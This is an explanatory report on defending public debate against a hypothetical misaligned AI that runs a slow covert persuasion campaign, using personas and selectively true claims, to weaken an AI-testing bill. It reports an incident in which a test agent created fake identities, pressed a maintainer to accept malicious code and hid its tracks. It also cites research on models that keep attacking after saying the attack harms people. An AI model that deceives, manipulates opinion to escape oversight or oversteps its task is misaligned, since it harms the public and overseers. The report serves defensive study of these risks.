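# Information defenses against a patient persuasion campaign by misaligned AI

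## What a patient AI persuasion campaign is

A patient persuasion campaign is a slow influence operation, a coordinated effort to change what people believe over months or years while hiding that it is coordinated or what its purpose is. Governments and companies have long run such campaigns with human staff. The newer worry is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, might run a campaign to advance those goals.

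The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) treats alignment as whether a model reliably does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. A system can fail that standard without malice, or even anything much like a wish, because its training rewarded something slightly different from what its developers intended. Saying that such a system "wants" an outcome is shorthand for saying that its behavior steers toward it.

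Public opinion affects those outcomes because people can correct the system, retrain it or switch it off. People who trust a system read fewer of its logs. Legislators who think the danger is exaggerated put off an inspection rule for a session, leaving another year without inspectors. A company that believes an AI agent is safe lets it spend money or change code. And if the groups that might jointly demand a shutdown are busy fighting each other, they don't make the demand. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the alignment researcher Beth Barnes (2021) describes manipulation as one tool among others that a power-seeking system might use. Persuasion may not be the most important one, since a system with superhuman strategic ability would have other tools.

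### Four features and an example

In a hypothetical case, a national legislature is debating a bill that would require outside testing of the most capable AI models before release and let a regulator halt a deployment. A misaligned AI, already widely used for research and drafting, has goals that outside testing might expose. Over eighteen months, it works to make the public and legislators comfortable with a weaker rule, under which developers test their own models and report once a year.

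Nearly everything the campaign publishes is true. For example, it reports that an outside test delayed a hospital's diagnostic tool for eleven weeks, and that testers flagged behavior that turned out to be harmless. It leaves out the faults the testers caught and the unrelated contract dispute that took up half of the eleven weeks. Such messages are accurate but misleading, because the selection or framing of true statements leads readers to a false conclusion. Someone fact-checking each line would find nothing to correct. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suspected in 2020 that selective and biased reporting does far more damage than fake news. If he was right, much of the public discussion of "misinformation" has been about the smaller problem.

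The messages appear under trusted personas. A persona is a consistent identity, human or artificial, under which someone publishes. One is a retired safety engineer with a newsletter, and another is a clinic manager who answers questions on a professional forum. Most of their posts are useful and unrelated to the bill. Some personas may be real people who publish an AI assistant's drafts under their own names.

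A patient campaign relies largely on trust, and Barnes explains how. Natural selection should have left humans fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers in short encounters, so she does not expect an easy trick that changes minds at once. But persuasion can last without such a trick if a person comes to prefer one source of advice and returns to it before the last effect wears off. Her example is an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters its user can check. The user then turns to it on matters he cannot check, and in time lets it summarize the news for him.

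The campaign also keeps to legitimate channels. It sends op-eds to newspapers, files comments in the public consultation and gives a trade association background papers. A moderator or clerk who looked at any one of these would see an ordinary contribution to a policy argument. The campaign is most vulnerable where it uses invented identities, because many platforms forbid them, but the real people who publish AI drafts don't break that rule.

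A patient campaign's slow pace also makes it hard to detect. Most alarms compare current figures, such as posts per hour, new accounts per day or poll results, with a recent baseline. A campaign that adds a little each week becomes part of that baseline. It can also wait for real events, such as a botched test or a change of minister, that would have shifted opinion somewhat anyway, so an analyst can't tell how much of the shift the campaign caused.

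Patience also makes a campaign harder to run. Barnes points out that a system can easily learn to persuade in conversations of minutes or hours, because it gets plenty of feedback quickly. It is much harder to find out whether someone has changed their mind in a way that lasts and affects what they do. Learning to act in the world over long periods is harder still. Barnes therefore expected that strong short-range persuasion might arrive some years before long-range strategic planning. A patient campaign needs both and is therefore more demanding than a flood of persuasive chatbots, so a defender should not assume that evidence about the chatbots settles questions about the campaign.

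### When true claims still add up to wrongful influence

Honest campaigners also choose their best evidence, repeat it for years and try to be liked. An association of small developers might oppose the same testing bill with the same hospital story. The association and the misaligned AI differ in what they conceal, not in whether their claims are true or how those claims affect opinion.

Hidden coordination makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. A legislator's aide who reads forty submissions from apparently unrelated people, all reporting trouble with outside testing, reasonably treats the agreement as evidence, because forty independent observers are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one system shaped all forty, the aide has something closer to a single observation. Hidden purpose keeps readers from allowing for the interests behind an argument. Anyone who reads the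 association's leaflet knows that its members would pay for the tests, and discounts the argument accordingly. Readers of the retired engineer's newsletter can't do this, because the interested party is an AI that the tests might expose, and the newsletter gives no sign of the AI's involvement.

Presenting evidence selectively is, by itself, a weaker ground for complaint. Every advocate does it, and legislatures cope by hearing the other side. It becomes serious when a persona poses as an impartial guide, because readers then assume the evidence is a fair sample.

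A rough test for distinguishing a persuasion campaign from open advocacy is whether readers would weigh the message differently if they knew what the sender was hiding. An AI that argued for weaker checks under its own name and declared its interest would count as an advocate, though an unsettling one. The test is imperfect because a whistleblower who writes under a pseudonym also hides something readers would like to know, but has a good reason to.

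Still, the test shows what a defense can safely target. A platform that suppressed every post that measurably moved readers toward weaker checks would catch the engineer's newsletter, but it would also catch the association's leaflet and the testimony of a real clinic manager who waited eleven weeks. The honest and dishonest versions can be identical word for word, so a filter that looks only at the text and its effect can't tell them apart. Barnes warns of a related danger, that whoever builds filters for truthfulness is likely to lock in the biases and assumptions people already hold. A defense that leaves honest advocacy alone has to act on the concealment or supply what the message left out.

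### From persuasion tools to "info defense"

Proposals for defending public debate began with concern about people using AI to persuade, rather than misaligned AI running its own campaign. Kokotajlo's 2020 speculation was about "persuasion tools": software that tests and targets propaganda, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaching programs that tell a user what to say next to a particular person. He expected gradual progress, with defenses improving too, and thought it unlikely that AI would drive the world insane. But he argued that even modest shifts matter, because a society that reasons a little worse is also worse at noticing and solving AI safety problems, which brings forward the date after which it is too late to act. He thought it possible but not probable that every side would get the same tools and the better-supported position would win. He gave a 5% chance that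 the whole issue was more important than AI alignment as usually understood.

Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, tied the subject more closely to misalignment. She argued that training a system to be convincing is much easier than training it to explain things correctly, and that the harder task is a special case of the alignment problem. Even a developer who doesn't want to manipulate anyone can get a manipulative system by rewarding whatever customers rate highly. She guessed that persuasion as a separate threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the standard alignment failures, but that about a quarter of those failures might include society-wide persuasion. The patient campaign belongs in that overlap. She made these guesses before ChatGPT existed. She gave a 30% chance that a capable general assistant would arrive well before strategic AI, and such an assistant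 now looks much less speculative. Her remedies included ways to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, filters that individuals could run, and ways to check that one is talking to a human.

The phrase "info defense" comes from Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum. His essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, proposed speeding up technologies that favor defenders and do not give more power to a central authority. Buterin distinguished info defense from cyber defense, where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is, such as someone who breaks into a digital wallet. In info defense they often cannot agree, so the defense has to draw on the judgment of a large group. His leading examples were prediction markets and Community Notes, the system on the social network X that displays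 users' corrections when people across the political spectrum approve of them.

Buterin had ordinary falsehoods, scams and overconfident pundits in mind. In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he reported that Community Notes was still doing well and that prediction markets had had a breakout year as a source of information. He also wrote that such tools should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge", which is much harder than correcting a false post. The objection he found most compelling was that strong AI may arrive within a few years, too soon for defensive technology alone to be enough. He and Kokotajlo discussed their differences directly later in 2025. Success against rumors on X is some evidence, though indirect, of how well these tools would work against a misaligned AI that tells the truth selectively.

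For a campaign like the one against the testing bill, the candidate defenses are these:

- Crowd notes are short corrections that users write and rate and that a platform shows under a post.
- Bridging-based ranking rewards approval from people who usually disagree, where ordinary ranking rewards total approval.
- A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, stating who or what made the file and how anyone edited it.
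- A prediction market trades contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so that observers can read the price as a probability.
- Investigators can look for the operation itself, in the accounts and infrastructure behind the messages.
- Analysts can look for shifts in opinion that seem too coordinated to be ordinary.
- AI companies can check private chatbot conversations for persuasion that no outsider would see.
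- Governments can set rules for the AI advisers and briefing tools that officials use.
- Readers can turn to an AI of their own, as a reading aid or personal assistant, to point out what a message omits.

### The nearest thing anyone has observed

In August 2026 the UK's AISI published its *Incident Report* on cybersecurity tests that had gone wrong. The testers had given AI agents a difficult challenge on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs.

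In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive. AISI treats the deception as a by-product of pursuing a hard task. In some runs, misconfigured instructions had made the task look impossible to complete by permitted means.

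It is unclear what the agent thought it was doing. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation and found that the model often described its targets as part of the exercise, for reasons that did not hold up. They then added evidence to the model's working summary that the maintainer was a real outsider. When asked directly, Mythos 5 now said that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking when allowed to resume the task. Six of the seven models in that comparison frequently showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. For defenders, this is the most transferable finding from the episode, because it means a model's sincere-sounding answer about whether it would manipulate people is poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

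The incident was very different from a patient persuasion campaign, though. It lasted only from July 25 to July 28. The agent sought one approval from one person rather than trying to persuade the public, and it pursued a goal its testers had set. Its methods were crude, involving malicious code and accounts that broke the platform's terms, whereas the campaign against the testing bill would use true stories in permitted places. Both use invented people to make one party look like several. AISI cautions that a small number of events under unusual conditions cannot show how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

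The maintainer also had an advantage that voters and legislators lack. A suspicious person can run code on an isolated machine and watch what it does, as one member of the public did, but there is no equivalent test for whether an argument about regulation is malicious.

### Five questions for any defense

The reasons the maintainer's review worked are also criteria for judging notes, markets or any other defense against the campaign on the testing bill.

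1. What signal does it act on? Code review acts on the code. A defense of public debate might act on a false sentence, a missing signature, a cluster of accounts or a moving price.
2. Does the campaign give that signal? Malicious code has to contain the malicious part somewhere. The engineer's newsletter need not contain a single false sentence.
3. Can the campaign adapt? The test agent was already considering a fresh identity within days, and eighteen months leaves far more room to drop whatever gets caught. But some adaptations are victories for the defender: a campaign that can continue only by declaring its author, or by reporting the faults that testers found, has stopped being the thing to worry about.
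4. Who sees the result? The maintainer was the one person whose approval counted. A correction that reaches a few readers of one post, or a finding that stays inside a platform's security team, may never reach the legislators who vote on the bill.
5. How soon? The refusal came before the code went in. For the testing bill the deadline is the vote, and for a belief that has spread over eighteen months it may be a good deal earlier.

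## Estimating how far such a campaign could move opinion

How much protection the testing bill needs depends on how far the campaign could shift opinion if nobody stopped it. A rough estimate requires four numbers. The first is reach, the share of the public that gets the message. The second is the persuasive effect, the percentage-point difference in average agreement between people exposed to the message and a control group. Much of that difference fades, so the third number is the share that remains when the legislature votes. The fourth is the share that opponents cancel by arguing back.

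average shift = reach × persuasive effect × share that lasts × (1 − share cancelled)

Researchers have measured the persuasive effect many times but its persistence only a few times. Estimates of reach are mostly guesswork. The experiments below don't measure cancellation, because the researchers didn't present participants with opposing arguments afterward.

### What one conversation can do

The best evidence on persuasive effect comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities released the study in June 2026 and later extended it. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, and preregistered all four by filing their plans before collecting the data.

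In the first three experiments, each paid online participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text chat with either a human persuader or a leading AI model without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The typical chat took 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so the comparison separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of talking to a chatbot.

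AI beat every group of human opponents, even though the researchers had made an effort to recruit good ones. They ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
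|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople picked by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's own effect was about 12.9 points, calculated by adding its lead over laypeople to the laypeople's effect. Eight hours of coaching did little to close the gap. The returning debaters used a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any moment in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

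When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, give or take 1.7 points. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. Under the restriction, the number of factual claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims moved people further, and this held about as well for false claims as for true ones. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

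The result for the slowed-down AI is a better estimate of what a persona could do. An AI posing as a retired safety engineer has to reply at a believable speed, and at that speed it argues about as well as a coached champion, moving opinion by nearly 10 points rather than 13. But it can hold a great many such conversations at once. An assistant that people know to be an AI has no reason to slow down.

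In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extends to behavior, at least for donations of up to £1.

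In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants. Five to ten months after their chats, among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, but it should carry the most weight in estimating persistence over an eighteen-month campaign because earlier follow-ups on AI conversations stopped at one or two months.

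### The 2025 studies of policies and elections

Two papers published together in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*, help to show which conditions the effect depends on.

The *Science* paper dealt with policy. Its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports tests of 19 models on UK adults across 707 political issues. In the last of three experiments, the leading commercial models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points. Some participants read a 200-word message written by AI instead of chatting. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. That figure matters here because readers don't converse with most of what the engineer's newsletter publishes.

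They also compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much public worry about AI persuasion has focused on personal targeting.

The claims that the models presented as facts were not always true. The researchers' automated checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But explicitly telling a model to use fabricated information led it to make more false claims without making it more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a by-product of making many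 claims, which suggests that a campaign restricted to accurate but misleading claims would lose little persuasive power, provided it had enough accurate claims to make.

The *Nature* paper was about elections. According to an AFP report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points toward Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shift among supporters of the opposing side reached 10 points. David Rand of Cornell, a senior author of both papers, said that about one in 25 US respondents changed their stated voting intention, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. Chatbots that had to argue without facts were far less persuasive. Most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, though models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more errors. Participants were told in advance that they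 would be talking to an AI, so disclosure alone did not remove the effect.

In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Rand has since estimated that chats averaging about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. The American figure was probably smaller because opinions about Trump and Harris were already so settled. Few people have such firm views about outside testing of AI models, so the policy results are likely the closer match for the bill.

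The two papers also report how much of the effect remained after one month. Rand told AFP that around half remained in Britain and a third in the United States. The preprint of the policy study gives a lower figure for Britain, with 36% to 42% remaining after conversations with GPT-4o.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven older studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations. The search for studies ended in May 2025. The AI models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and several wrote only a single short message. Results varied greatly between studies. The AI model, format and topic together accounted for about 82% of that variation, but no single factor reliably explained it on its own. With only 12 estimates, a statistical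 model with several factors tends to fit well even if those factors have no real effect, so this only weakly suggests why later studies found an AI advantage. The meta-analysis does not contradict the 2026 result, since it covers weaker systems in less favorable conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose that the campaign on the testing bill reaches 10% of voters once, with a conversation worth 12.9 points, and that a third to a half of the effect lasts. Ignoring opponents for the moment, the average shift across all voters is

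0.10 × 12.9 × (1/3 to 1/2) ≈ 0.4 to 0.6 points.

The formula combines inputs that don't fit together neatly. The 12.9 comes from the 2026 study of expert persuaders. The third to a half comes from Rand's account of the two 2025 papers, which used older models and measured persistence after only a month. The 10% is an assumption. In the 2026 study's follow-up, 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months, and using that figure lowers the estimate to about 0.2 points.

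Reach could also be much lower than 10%. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a US midterm campaign whose chatbot text messages drew a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Reach could be much higher if the misaligned AI is itself an assistant that half the public uses. The table varies the inputs but still leaves out opponents.

| Case | Reach | Effect (points) | Share that lasts | Average shift (points) |
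|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 12.9 | a third to a half | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Persistence over 5 to 10 months | 10% | 12.9 | 14% | 0.2 |
| Persona writing at human speed | 10% | 9.7 | a third to a half | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Short written message, no chat | 10% | 7 | a third to a half | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Opinions as settled as in the 2024 US election | 10% | 4 | a third | 0.1 |
| AI set up for maximum persuasion | 10% | 15.9 | a third to a half | 0.5 to 0.8 |
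| Unsolicited text messages | 1.7% | 12.9 | a third to a half | 0.07 to 0.1 |
| Assistant used by half the public | 50% | 12.9 | a third to a half | 2.2 to 3.2 |

The 15.9-point figure is the 2025 policy study's estimate for an AI that combines the most persuasive model, training and instructions from its experiments. Even that adds little to the starting case. The same researchers estimated that using ten times more computing power in training would add only about 1.6 points to the effect of a conversation. Reach matters far more because it can plausibly vary by a factor of thirty. Defenders with limited time should therefore spend more of it finding out who the campaign talks to than measuring how persuasive it is.

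An average shift of half a point on a 100-point scale would be trivial for most public questions, but that average includes the majority of the public, whom the campaign never reached. If one in ten of the people reached switched sides, as in Canada and Poland, and a third of those switches lasted, the campaign would have moved about 0.3% of all voters. At the US rate, it would have moved about 0.1%. Either shift could change the outcome only if the question were already very close.

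The campaign may not need to persuade the average voter. A few hundred legislators and their aides will decide the testing bill, and reaching most of them is much more plausible than reaching most of the public. If the campaign reached all of them, the lasting shift would be about 4 to 6 points based on the one-month figures, or 1.9 based on the longer follow-up. Nobody has run these experiments on legislators, who know more than the average participant and regularly hear from lobbyists. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the issue well (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0).

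Opponents lower all these figures. If supporters of outside testing reach half of the same people with equally strong arguments, they cancel about half the shift, and the starting case falls to between 0.2 and 0.3 points. They can do this without knowing that an AI is behind the other side, since the answer to the hospital story is the same whoever tells it. But they have to know that the story is circulating and who is hearing it, so they can't reply to an argument made in a private chat the way they could reply to an op-ed the next morning.

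The formula also assumes a single contact, but a patient campaign would make many. Suppose a person has one 12.9-point conversation a month, keeps 40% of the accumulated effect until the next, and the effects simply add. The shift measured just before each new conversation would then climb toward 8.6 points, and the public average toward 0.9 with 10% reach. These estimates are probably too high, since people who already agree have less room to move and people who see the same case repeatedly may stop reading. On the other hand, an effect that lost 60% every month would fall to about 1% of its original size after five months, while in the 2026 follow-up 14% remained after five to ten. The two figures come from different studies, but together they suggest that part of the effect fades quickly and part of it lasts. It is unknown whether the lasting part grows with repetition, and Hackenburg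 and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### Why the effect hasn't shown up in the field

After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli looked for signs of AI influence and found almost none. Some should be visible by now if AI is this good at persuasion and anyone can rent it. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, but they lost badly and did about four points worse in key races than the polls had predicted. Few voters replied to the chatbot texts, and only 10% to 20% of those who did stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The covert foreign operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject also had no real audience.

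His explanation is that the experiments test persuasion in unusually easy conditions. Unlike the people a canvasser meets at the front door, participants have signed up, read long, dense messages attentively, and trust the AI as a source by default.

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reached a similar view two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI can persuade people but calls this the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is hard, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the price of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of roughly a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign manager but would hardly transform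 campaigning.

Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in their 2025 policy study that it was unclear how far people would sustain demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey, and they called this a critical bottleneck.

Tadepalli's reply rate of 1.7% is stronger evidence than the election result. It measures reach directly, and it counts against plans to persuade strangers by text. The election result is weaker evidence because the large effects come from conversations, not from ads, even those made with AI. Even if the laboratory figures carried over in full, the table above implies a shift of well under one point at the reach these campaigns probably had, which would be too small to detect with a polling error of four points in either direction. The midterms therefore looked much as one would expect even if every number in the 2026 study were correct.

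The field record is also incomplete, because it includes only campaigns that announced themselves and covert ones that somebody caught. It would miss an operation that passed for ordinary debate. It would also miss one whose effect built up over years, because few people have had access to highly persuasive AI for that long. Scarce attention is also less of a limit when people bring their questions to the AI themselves, as hundreds of millions now do each week. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* goes further and describes a scenario in which an AI works on a person's close allies, constituents and social media feed all at once, so that even someone who refused to talk to it would hear its case from people they trust.

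This reply is correct, but it can excuse any absence of evidence, because a successful secret campaign, a failed one and no campaign at all leave the same public record. The reply shows that the field results can't rule out a patient campaign, but it gives no reason to think that one would work. For the testing bill, it is probably fairest to treat the channels separately. The sceptics are likely right about strangers' messages and unfamiliar accounts, which get little attention and, when measured, few replies. The sceptics have shown much less about an assistant that people already consult, or a newsletter that people have read for a year.

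### What would separate the two views

More election results won't show how far such a campaign could move opinion, because ordinary polls are too imprecise to detect small shifts. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is a reasonable guess, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 2 points. To detect a half-point shift reliably, a researcher would need about 40,000 people in each group.

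Measuring the effect only among people the campaign reached would take a far smaller sample. About 2,700 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect the 1.9-point effect that remained after several months in the 2026 study. A field experiment could randomly offer an AI conversation to some voters and not others, then survey everyone months later in a poll that appears unrelated. The analysis would have to include people who ignored the offer, since leaving them out would limit it to willing participants, as in the laboratory. If reach and persistence turn out close to the laboratory inputs, the formula holds up. If even the people who accept the offer forget the conversation within weeks, Tadepalli and Simon are right about persistence as well as attention.

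The most important case for a patient campaign, in which people use a biased assistant every day for months, needs a different experiment. Volunteers would agree that their everyday assistant might favor one side of a few low-stakes questions, such as a local parking scheme, without knowing which questions or which side. They would use it normally for six months while a control group used an unbiased assistant, and the researchers would reveal everything at the end. The volunteers would not be paid to listen, because they would be asking for help with their own affairs. If the shift in opinion were no larger in the sixth month than in the first, a longer campaign would do little more than prolong the shift, and the estimate of 0.4 to 0.6 points would look about right or somewhat high. If the shift kept growing, every single-conversation figure in the table would be too low.

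## Testing crowd-written notes against accurate but misleading posts

People who oppose the campaign can cancel part of its effect, but only if their answer reaches the readers who saw the argument. Crowd notes address this by putting the answer under the post. But most research on crowd notes concerns false posts, and the campaign on the testing bill publishes very few of those.

### From proposal to display

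To join Community Notes on X, a user needs six months on the platform and a verified phone number. Newcomers start by rating other people's notes and later earn the right to write their own, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Writers keep that right only while raters find most of their notes helpful.

A note's writer classifies a post as either potentially misleading or not misleading and explains why, usually with a link. Other contributors then rate the note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". Until they agree, its status is "Needs More Ratings". A note needs at least five ratings for any verdict and in practice about ten to become Helpful, according to X's team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The scoring formula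 requires approval from raters who usually disagree, so a large majority isn't enough. X locks a note's status two weeks after its creation.

Ordinary readers see a note only if it reaches Helpful status and calls the post misleading, so they never see a note that vouches for a post, as Wack and Warren point out in *Fact-check?* (2026). In the debate over the testing bill, a note writer who thinks a post is true but incomplete therefore has to label the post misleading. And if the campaign encourages people to doubt a genuine report of faults that testers caught, no note can confirm the report.

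People who liked, reposted or replied to a post get a notification once its note has been visible for 24 hours. Elon Musk announced in July 2026 that X would also send them a direct message, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). People who only read the post get neither the notification nor the message.

Meta now has notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and has ended professional fact-checking in the United States. In September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step toward replacing fact-checkers there too, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation, said notes were not an adequate replacement. In 2025, TikTok was introducing a version called Footnotes and YouTube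 was testing one on videos, according to *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025). In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), Selvam, Baxter and colleagues could find only two companies, X and Meta, that had disclosed how they score notes. X also publishes its notes and ratings after 48 hours, so nearly everything researchers know about notes comes from X.

### How many notes appear, and how late

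By January 2025, X's contributors had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% were rated Helpful, 4.0% were rated Not Helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the US think tank R Street analyzed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Its counts imply that a slightly higher share, 9.6%, became Helpful.

More raters would solve only part of the problem of undecided notes. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of these notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had ten or more, but their raters still hadn't agreed.

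The share of misleading posts that carry a note matters more to an assessor than the share of notes that succeed. Wack and Warren come closest to measuring the first share. They collected 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 on which someone had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, a question such as "is this true?" By October, 84.4% of the posts had no note of any kind, and 3.3% had one on display. Weighting the posts by likes raises the displayed share to 5.3%. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged the post true about half the time, so many of these posts didn't deserve a note. But even if every displayed note were on a post that Grok called false, only about one in ten of the posts it called false would have had one.

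Crowd-written notes are scarcest on the topics that divide opinion most. The Straits Times reported that the media-rating company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it identified about the 2026 US midterms. A study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) summarizes, found that the notes system consistently under-moderates polarizing posts around elections.

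Estimates of delay depend on the starting point. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, using data from January 2023 to May 2025. The R Street analysis measured from when the note was written and found a median of about six hours to a verdict, though a tenth of notes took nearly two days or longer. A few very slow notes can raise an average, so the typical delay after a post is probably shorter than 65.7 hours.

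### What a displayed note changes

People share a post much less once a note appears on it, according to two of the main studies, both cited by Miller and colleagues. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped 46% after a note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that their authors deleted them.

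The effect over a post's whole life can be much smaller. If 70% of a post's reposts happen before its note appears, cutting the remaining 30% by 46% removes only about 14% of the total. Engadget reported that a study of 237,180 posts with notes, published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, found that notes often come too late for the early stage when posts spread fastest.

A note's delay may do less harm against a patient campaign, because a useful post on a professional forum can keep attracting readers for months. But the missing facts may also take months to come out. A contributor could still propose a new note then, though an old post probably won't attract enough raters to approve it.

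The evidence on belief is thinner. Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trust a note that explains the problem more than a generic warning label. A review, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), reports that notes reduced belief in misleading posts about as much as suggesting relevant news articles did. But it describes the data on effectiveness as insufficient overall, and it also cites evidence that notes can bring an account more likes and followers. For the testing bill, the belief that matters is whether outside testing is worth having, and a reader could accept everything in a note about the hospital and still conclude that it isn't.

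### A post with nothing false in it

Suppose the retired engineer posts this on X: "The hospital's diagnostic tool went through outside testing and reached patients eleven weeks late. The behavior that worried the testers turned out to be harmless. The bill would make outside testing compulsory." All three sentences are true. A reader will conclude that the testing kept the tool from patients for eleven weeks and achieved nothing.

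The post leaves out what would have happened without the test. The contract dispute took up half of the eleven weeks, so the tool would have been more than five weeks late anyway, and it would have arrived with the faults that the testers caught. A useful note might read: "A contract dispute unrelated to testing caused about half of this delay. The testers also found other faults, which the developer fixed before release." Each statement would need a link. If the contract is confidential and nobody has published the test report, even a good writer would have no evidence to link to.

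This narrow note has a reasonable chance of approval because it addresses only the example in the post and gives two facts that anyone can check. But the case for the bill depends on how often outside tests find serious faults and how long they usually take, compared with developers' own tests. Many raters would see a note with those figures as part of the argument over the bill.

They would have a point, because nothing in the post is wrong. The note is justified only if the post left out something important, and people's judgment of that depends partly on what they think of the bill. Since 2023 the rating form has let contributors say that no note is needed because a post expresses an opinion. Supporters of testing might find the note helpful while opponents choose that option. X also has a filter that stops a note whose early support comes mainly from one side, even if most of its ratings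 are positive.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes an AI note writer whose operator ran into this problem repeatedly. The operator hoped to put local stories in context, for example by adding research on how rare voter fraud is to a post about one real case, but raters frequently rejected notes that went beyond the specific allegation. They also voted down well-established facts that were inconvenient to their side, sometimes saying the note was just an opinion. This is one person's experience with an unusually bitter subject, but in both the voter-fraud post and the hospital post, a true incident suggests a misleading general claim.

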